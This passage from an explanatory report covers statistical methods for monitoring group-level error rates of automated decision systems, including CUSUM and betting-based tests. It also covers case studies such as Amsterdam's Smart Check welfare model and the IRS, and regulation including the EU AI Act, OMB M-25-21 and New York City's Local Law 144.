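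This remedy makes each test much less sensitive. Group B makes about 183 sound claims a week. If its underlying false positive rate is 10%, the weekly rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the office could raise an alarm only when the weekly rate reached 16.9%. A lasting rise to 13% would take about 17 weeks to detect on average.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, detects lasting changes sooner by adding up deviations that would each be too small to trigger an alarm. Each week, the office adds the new rate to a running total, then subtracts the target rate and a small allowance called the slack. If the total falls below zero, the office resets it to zero. If the total passes a limit, the monitor triggers an alarm.

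Here the target for group B is 10%, the slack is 2 percentage points and the limit is 8. Every week has 183 sound claims:

| Week | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Rate minus 12% | Running total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 10.9% | −1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 8.7% | −3.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 13.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 27 | 14.8% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 23 | 12.6% | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 28 | 15.3% | 3.3 | 7.8 |
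| 7 | 25 | 13.7% | 1.7 | 9.5 (alarm) |

No single week reaches 16.9%, so the 52 separate tests would have raised no alarm. The CUSUM total was last at zero in week 2, which suggests the rise began around then. With these settings, a rise to 13% would take about eight weeks to detect on average, and a doubling to 20% would take one or two. If the true rate stayed at 10%, false alarms would occur less than once in ten years on average.

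Missed claims are harder to monitor this way. The office checks about 19 cleared claims from group B a week and finds a faulty one roughly every two weeks. If the group's false negative rate rose from 50% to 75%, the sample would contain about 42 faulty claims over a year instead of 28. The office would need most of a year to be reasonably sure the change was real.

The settings also depend on the data used to choose them. Roy and colleagues used a CUSUM to monitor gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients. At their reference setting, it raised 27 false alarms and missed eight real shifts. These failures depended much more on which random set of patients the researchers generated than on the disease, so an alarm limit tuned on one set didn't work reliably on another. This suggests the office should test its limit on several past periods rather than one quiet quarter.

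### Methods that allow constant checking

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that an ordinary 95% range loses its guarantee if the analyst keeps checking the results and stops when they seem clear. A confidence sequence gives a range at each moment, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true value, so the office can check as often as it likes and stop at any time.

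Tests by betting offer the same freedom. In the method of Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that a system treats two groups differently. At each step, the auditor takes one new case from each group, and the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (result in group B − result in group A)

A result is 1 if the system flagged the case and 0 if it didn't. The gambler must choose the stake λ before seeing the results. To compare false positive rates, the auditor uses only sound claims.

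If the rates are equal, no betting strategy can make money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the gambler ever reaching $20 to at most 5%, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore stop and report a difference as soon as the money reaches $20.

With λ fixed at 0.5, the gambler's money grows by half when the system flags only the claim from group B, and halves when it flags only the one from group A. At false positive rates of 10% and 1%, the first happens in 9.9% of pairs and the second in 0.9%. The money grows by about 3.4% per pair and reaches $20 after about 90 pairs, which is less than a week's claims from group B. Chugg and colleagues instead adjust the stake after each pair, so that the money grows quickly when there is a real difference.

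The office already knows that its groups differ, so it would learn little from testing whether the rates are exactly equal. It could instead use the method to test whether the gap exceeds some tolerance. The method can use cases sampled with unequal but known probabilities, as in counter-sampling, and the researchers extend it to models and populations that change over time. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) presents similar tests for auditors who query a system from outside, using as few queries as possible to decide whether a gap is within a tolerance.

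Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that give a new estimate and range after every decision. In a pointwise monitor, the range at any one chosen moment has a 95% chance of containing the true value. In a uniform monitor, the ranges have a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment, including future ones, so they have to be wider. After a year's 9,500 sound claims in group B, their formulas give a margin of 1.4 percentage points for the pointwise monitor and 3.1 for the uniform one.

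The monitors were fast and accurate in simulated lending and college admissions when every relevant state of the process was observable. Updates took at most about 54 millionths of a second on average. When part of the process was hidden, the monitors needed vast amounts of data. In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, narrowing the margin from 1 to 0.1 would take about 4 billion observations for one measure of the gap between groups and about a trillion for the ordinary difference in approval rates. The main reason was a very cautious assumption about how long the starting point continues to affect the process.

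The guarantees apply only to the "static" case in the title, where the probabilities behind the decisions stay the same. A monitor that averages over the whole history will therefore respond slowly when an update changes those probabilities. A CUSUM is better for detecting a recent change, while a confidence sequence is more useful for measuring a stable gap.

### A CUSUM after a fairness correction

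Narla's evaluation, published in September 2026, used a CUSUM to monitor models after a correction meant to make them fairer. The correction gave each group its own threshold so that the models would select similar shares of every group. Narla tested the correction in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education, with 21 combinations of model and subject in total.

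Narla then simulated a gradual relapse in which the gap in selection rates moved, over a series of steps, 60% of the way back to its size before the correction. The monitor added up any excess over 0.11 (a tolerance of 0.10 plus a slack of 0.01) and raised an alarm when the total passed 0.1.

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---:|
| Alarm within two steps, because the correction had never brought the gap below 0.10 | 9 |
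| Alarm seven or eight steps into the simulated relapse | 5 |
| No alarm | 7 |

The first result is the most useful in practice because it shows that a monitor running from the day of deployment can detect a failed correction, even before anything changes. The tolerance can also make the monitor miss a growing gap. In one of the seven without an alarm, the gap rose from 0.010 to about 0.13, but too late in the simulation for the excess to add up to 0.1.

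Some of the immediate alarms came from very small groups. In a model predicting income from US census data, the gap after the correction was 0.373 when Narla counted every group, but 0.078 when groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded. With that minimum group size, the model would have started within the tolerance. The simulation shows how the monitor responds to a relapse of a chosen size, not how often corrections fail in real use.

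The monitor also tracked selection rates instead of error rates. It could detect the doubling in group B because the system flags more people there, but it would not detect a drop in accuracy if the number of people flagged stayed the same.

### Late outcomes, new claimants and new versions

Even a good monitor can give misleading figures if outcomes arrive late. Suppose that by the end of June the office has finished 323 of its 538 investigations in group B. Investigations of honest claimants with simple papers tend to finish first, so only 23 of these 323 claims turn out to be faulty. Measured precision is 7% at that point, but rises to 12% once every investigation is complete.

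The office can avoid this by grouping claims by decision date and measuring each group at the same age, say 90 days after the decision. Until then, it can report the share of investigations completed and watch figures that are available immediately, such as flag rates and the distribution of scores. These figures can serve as warning signs but can't replace error rates. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* studies this kind of substitute monitoring. It recommends methods that remain valid when the data are checked constantly, but its evaluation uses simple thresholds.

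A group's error rate can also change because the mix of people applying changes. Suppose group B's false positive rate is 30% for first-time claimants and 5% for everyone else. If first-time claimants make up 20% of sound claims, the group's rate is 10%. If a factory closes and their share rises to 60%, the group's rate rises to 20%, although the system treats each kind of claimant as before. Weighting the new claims to match the old mix, as Pfohl and colleagues recommend for comparisons between groups, would bring the rate back to 10% and show that the change in mix caused the increase, though the high rate for first-time claimants would still deserve attention.

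In a changing population, a stable average error rate can also hide a problem, because errors may rise in one part and fall in another. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes comparing two periods with a test that uses people's characteristics together with whether the predictions about them were correct. This test can detect a change in one part of the population that the average does not show. Identifying which group accounts for the change remains an open problem, but the paper suggests searching for the most affected group above a preset minimum size.

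When the office updates its model, it should start a new series of figures but keep the old target. Otherwise, small increases in the error rate could build up undetected. Four updates that each added 1.5 percentage points would take group B's error rate from 10% to 16%, but a CUSUM with a slack of 2 points might never raise an alarm if its target were reset to the new rate each time. The office can also run the old and new versions on the same claims for a few weeks before switching, so that any difference comes from the model and not from a change in claimants.

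### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model for bias, corrected it and tested it again before using it on real applicants. The model scored new welfare applications to decide which ones the city should investigate. It used 15 characteristics, not including gender, nationality or age. The city had trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

As Lighthouse Reports describes, the city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than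 women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

The city then changed how much each past case counted when it retrained the model. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But full-time parents with sound applications had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened this gap. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis.

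In 2023, the city used the corrected model on live applications, and the pattern reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people. A low threshold would explain the extra flags, but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may have played a part. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22%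 higher for women would be a difference of 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 7 points.

Accounts of the pilot differ on its dates and on whether caseworkers also screened the applications. Lighthouse Reports says that it ran from June to August 2023 and that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, dates the pilot to April to July. That entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than the existing process. This description misleads readers because it reflects the results from before the pilot and leaves out the later ones.

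In November 2023, the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, which had cost about €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants. The pilot's manager had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Ending the project protected applicants from a model that had failed on both of its aims, but it returned them to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision".

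### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm shows that the figures have moved, but not why. The office should decide in advance who will respond, how quickly, and who has the power to suspend the system. The response could go in this order:

1. Check the data for duplicated claims, unfinished investigations and changes in how staff record groups.
2. Compare the date of the change with model updates, new thresholds and shifts in the mix of claimants.
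3. Limit the harm while the investigation continues, for example by paying flagged claims in the affected group before checking them.
4. Examine extra random cases from the group, both flagged and cleared.
5. Repair the system, return to the previous version or switch it off by a fixed deadline.
6. Find the people affected since the change began and correct their cases.

The third step matters because a careful investigation takes time. While group B's false positive rate stays at 20%, the system wrongly flags about 18 more people a week than before. The office can act on a plausible alarm without waiting for proof of the cause, as long as the protective step takes little work and is easy to reverse. If the office raises the threshold for everyone instead, it should also check more of the cleared claims.

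Before switching a system off, the benefits office needs to know how well the alternative works. Amsterdam could compare its system with its caseworkers because it had measured the caseworkers' errors before the pilot. The benefits office could do the same by having caseworkers screen a small random share of claims without seeing the model's scores, and reporting their error rates alongside the model's every quarter.

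## Surveys of what organisations do, and what the law requires

Organisations seldom publish error rates by group or describe how they check cleared cases, so evidence on how common these practices are comes mainly from interviews, surveys and government audits. These sources depend on what organisations know about their own systems and are willing to disclose. The main European and American rules on automated decisions require only parts of these practices.

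### What monitoring specialists find difficult

The US standards institute NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release. One was for 33 federal employees and another for 26 invited specialists from universities, companies and civil society. The third had 157 participants, including software developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI. In all, about 200 of the specialists came from outside government. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, combined notes from these workshops with a review of 87 papers, and sorted the statements into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply them to the invented benefits office:

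| Kind of monitoring | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Has the false negative rate risen since last year? |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Do some claims go through before the model scores them? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do investigators understand why the model flagged a claim? |
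| Security | Attacks and misuse | Have fraudsters learned which answers avoid a flag? |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Does the office keep the records it must keep? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Do honest people stop claiming because they fear an investigation? |

Measuring error rates belongs mostly to the first kind, where the main obstacle was a lack of reliable true answers. One paper in the review describes such answers as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after release. Participants also wanted agreed baseline figures and thresholds that would trigger a response. They found it hard to detect gradual changes and expensive to monitor a system for years. They did not agree on how often to measure, and one participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous.

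Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to find. An office does this when it reports only the precision of its flags, because its investigators have already produced that data. Incident reports have a similar weakness. Participants thought incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage, and one reviewed paper raises the question of how it can capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and invisible in any single case. A tenfold gap in false positive rates can be harm of this kind, since each claimant sees only their own investigation.

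Neither of the study's lists of gaps and barriers includes random checks of cleared cases. Rao and colleagues use the term "feedback loops" for the ways people and AI systems influence each other, not for decisions that distort a system's own records. This may be because the study focuses on generative AI, such as chatbots, whose answers do not divide neatly into flagged and cleared cases.

The study is good evidence that these difficulties exist, but it can't show how many organisations face them, because the workshops did not use a random sample. NIST chose whom to invite to the two smaller ones, and its staff took notes instead of recording the discussions. One participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures, a doubt that applies to most surveys of practice.

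### Why teams struggle to evaluate by group

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) used interviews and workshops to ask 33 people who build AI systems, from ten teams at three technology companies, how their teams would compare a system's performance across groups.

The practitioners were unsure which performance measures to use, which groups to examine and where to find suitable data on those groups. These problems compound one another, because a team can't decide which error matters most until it knows whom the system affects, and it may drop a group from the analysis because it has no data on it.

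Business priorities made the choices harder. Teams tended to concentrate on their customers, who are not always the people most at risk from an error. For example, a benefits office may be the customer for a fraud model that wrongly flags claimants. Companies also wanted products they could release widely, but the groups that matter differ between countries.

Each participant worked at one of three technology companies. A small local authority that buys its software may face different problems, such as having no access to the model or nobody to analyse its results. But the interviews suggest that telling teams to "test for bias" is not enough, because somebody still has to choose the groups and the measure, and pay for the data.

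### How many hospitals check their own tools

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers for 2023 to a yearly survey on information technology in American hospitals. They found that 65% used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that provided their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% said they had used their own patients' data to evaluate them for accuracy, and 44% said they had done so for bias.

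These figures mean that about 40% of all the hospitals used models and checked their accuracy locally, and about 29% used models and checked them for bias. Local checks matter because a model's performance can vary between hospitals, as it did when researchers tested Epic's sepsis models. Hospitals were more likely to report local checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models. Patients at poorer, independent hospitals may therefore be less likely to benefit from such checks.

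A hospital that reports checking for bias may have compared error rates for several groups every month, or compared average scores for men and women once. Its survey answer doesn't show whether it looked for missed patients, how many cases it examined or whether it changed anything as a result. The person who filled in the questionnaire may not have known what the clinical teams had done.

The results of such a survey are also uncertain because some hospitals don't reply. Suppose half of the hospitals that use models responded, and 44% of those reported checking for bias. The true share among all hospitals with models could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the others had checked, to 72%, if all of them had. Researchers can adjust for differences in size or location, but they have to assume that, among hospitals of the same kind, those that responded and those that didn't are equally likely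 to check for bias. Analysts make the same assumption when they estimate errors among cases nobody examined.

### The American tax authority's loss of specialists

The IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and had 126 active ones by June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. Forty-three of the 126 were meant to improve tax compliance or detect fraud, and 18 of those 43 were already in operation. Most of the 43 give an official a risk score or a recommendation, and the official decides whether to start an audit or investigation.

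The staff available to oversee these systems shrank sharply in 2025. The research and analytics unit told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of the unit's staff. The team responsible for AI governance lost more than three quarters of its staff, including contractors. The agency could not replace them because of a hiring freeze and had no plan to close the skills gaps.

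The governance team stopped reviewing the quality of entries in the agency's AI inventory, and GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the AI uses had no stated benefit. The inventory also omitted several tools that help build criminal cases, so an oversight team relying on it would not know to ask for their error rates. The officials responsible left these tools out partly because they did not realise that the rules covered AI bought from contractors.

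One entry covered a model that the IRS had developed to select tax returns for research audits. Two other parts of the agency were now using it to select returns for risk-based audits. IRS officials saw these as a single use because the goals were similar, but GAO wanted separate entries so that the agency could weigh the risks in each setting. GAO's approach is safer for error rates because the three programmes may deal with different taxpayers, so a false positive rate from one may not hold in the others.

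IRS officials also expected a shortage of audit data for training and updating models, because fewer enforcement staff will conduct fewer audits. The effect on error measurement will depend on whether the agency cuts its random audits or only its ordinary ones.

GAO found that the IRS had less capacity to monitor its models, but it did not measure the models' errors, so its findings do not show that they had become less accurate. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify the AI skills it lacks. In February 2026 it also brought back independent reviews by internal experts for AI uses it classes as high-impact.

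### The EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems used to assess eligibility for public benefits, evaluate creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, who use it. A city that builds its own model to screen welfare applications can be both.

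Most of the duties for these systems are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses mentioned above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay covers Article 15, on accuracy and robustness. The European Commission's *Article 15* explains that providers must design a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose throughout its life, and that the instructions must state its accuracy and the measures used. The article does not specify false positive or false negative rates. Two other parts of the Act come closer to requiring figures by group. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe performance for specific groups "when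 appropriate", and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on whom the system is meant to be used.

These duties would probably reveal the accuracy gap between the invented office's two groups, but might not show whether the mistakes were wrongful flags or missed claims.

Article 15 also has a rule on feedback loops, which applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers must develop these systems to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The rule clearly covers a lending model that updates itself every night, but it's less clear whether it covers a model like Rotterdam's, which stayed fixed until the city retrained it each year. Article 10 may partly cover such models, because it requires providers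 to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs.

The rule in Article 15 does not cover a benefits office that never retrains its model but judges the model only by the claims it flagged, a practice that misses any claims the model wrongly cleared.

Article 72 is more relevant to such an office. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must also write a monitoring plan. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the purpose is to let providers learn from experience and correct problems in time.

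This amounts to a duty to measure repeatedly, but the article sets no frequency, does not require separate results for each group and does not mention cleared cases. Providers may depend on deployers for data. If a city checks only flagged claims, the company that supplied its model will receive results only for those. The duty excludes sensitive operational data from police and other law enforcement bodies, so a provider of face recognition software might not learn how often its product misleads investigators.

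The original Act would have let the Commission impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The omnibus removed this power to give providers more flexibility. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template, which could recommend measuring error rates by group and randomly checking cleared cases.

The omnibus did not postpone Article 72 itself. But neither the rules that define a high-risk system nor the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check will apply before December 2027, so the article probably has little practical effect until then.

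Operators of a high-risk system put into service before the new rules apply have to comply only if they later make significant changes to its design. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged lending model without having to comply. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### The memorandum for American federal agencies

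In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects and monitor them for poor performance and harm. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

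M-25-21 requires monitoring to continue after a system's release, but it does not require agencies to measure error rates by group or check a random sample of cleared cases. The 2024 memorandum it replaced required agencies to assess whether AI that affected people's rights performed significantly worse for some demographic groups than for others. M-25-21 no longer explicitly requires this assessment, but agencies can still do it, and anti-discrimination law may give them a reason to.

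Monitoring also requires staff, and the IRS had lost most of its AI governance team by the time its monitoring duties took effect.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

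The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate to get an impact ratio. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

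Selection rates are not error rates, because they don't take into account who was qualified. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 400 of each are qualified:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Selected | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 180 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 55% | 75% |

The impact ratio is 1.0, although the tool rejects three quarters of the qualified women and just over half of the qualified men. Conversely, if 300 men and 200 women were qualified and the tool selected exactly those people, it would make no mistakes, but the women's impact ratio would be 0.67.

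Selection rates are practical because an employer can calculate them without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. They are useful as a warning sign, but an auditor who wants to know whether the tool makes mistakes has to examine applicants' qualifications, including those of a sample of the people it rejected.

Few employers seem to have published audits. In early 2024, Wright, Muenster and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* that student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions for the law to apply, and an outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the rules.

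The city's enforcement relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor guide to compliance because applicants may not know that software rejected them. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, compared the city's checks of 32 companies with the auditors' own. The city had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors identified at least 17 possible ones.

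None of these rules requires an organisation to do everything needed to measure its errors:

| Rule | Error rates by group | Repeated measurement | Random checks of cleared cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy by group in some documents, but not false positive or false negative rates | Yes, with no set frequency | No |
| M-25-21 | No | Yes, for high-impact AI | No |
| Local Law 144 | No, only selection or scoring rates | Yes, at least yearly while the tool is in use | No |

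Lawmakers could require random checks, as the American rules on food assistance and unemployment insurance already do.

### The dispute over collecting group data

An organisation cannot calculate error rates by ethnicity or disability unless it collects or estimates those characteristics. Many people are understandably reluctant to share such information. A leak could expose someone's health or religion, staff could use the data to discriminate, and a government could later use it for a different purpose. Participants in NIST's workshops described a similar conflict between respecting users' privacy and opening a system to scrutiny.

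The argument for collecting ethnicity data is that a model can disadvantage an ethnic group without using ethnicity, and an organisation cannot detect this without the data. DWP, for example, could not compare ethnic groups when it assessed its advances model.

EU law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations normally may not process. Sex and age are not special categories, so an office can usually compare error rates for men and women under the ordinary data protection rules. The original Act made an exception that let only providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extended this exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences, which could shut some groups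 out of public services.

To use this permission, the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must also restrict and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These strict conditions address many of the privacy objections, but they could make long-term monitoring harder. An office that deletes its ethnicity data after fixing a model can't use them to check whether the gap has returned a year later, though it can keep the group totals. The ban on access by other parties could also make it difficult to give individual records to an outside auditor.

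For deployers, this is only a permission. The text expressly creates no duty to look for bias, so an organisation that does not want to know about bias can still decline to collect the data. The bodies that enforce equality law can ask supervisors for documents that the AI Act requires, but those documents may contain no error rates by ethnicity if nobody calculated them.

Americans also disagree about how the law should treat differences between groups. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it harms one group disproportionately without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted this doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a company that required diplomas and test scores without showing that they were related to the work.

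President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, issued in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to begin removing them. It argues that the disparate-impact doctrine treats unequal outcomes as near-proof of discrimination, and so pushes employers to balance decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive its funding. The order could not repeal laws that Congress passed, such as the 1991 act that made the doctrine part of employment law, and individuals can still sue under them.

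The order's critics reply that intent is very hard to prove, particularly when a decision comes from software that nobody designed to discriminate. They add that a gap alone does not make an employer liable. The employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, although the practice may still be unlawful if a less harmful alternative would work as well.

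A gap between groups can arise when everyone is held to the same standard, so it does not prove unfair treatment. But researchers had to compare groups to find that the care programme algorithm passed over sick Black patients. Even someone who thinks the law should punish only deliberate discrimination needs group data to find out whether an organisation holds one group to a stricter standard.

Fear of legal action can also discourage companies from measuring gaps between groups, because their records may become evidence against them in court. Weaker disparate-impact rules would reduce this fear, but they would also remove one of the main reasons to look for gaps.
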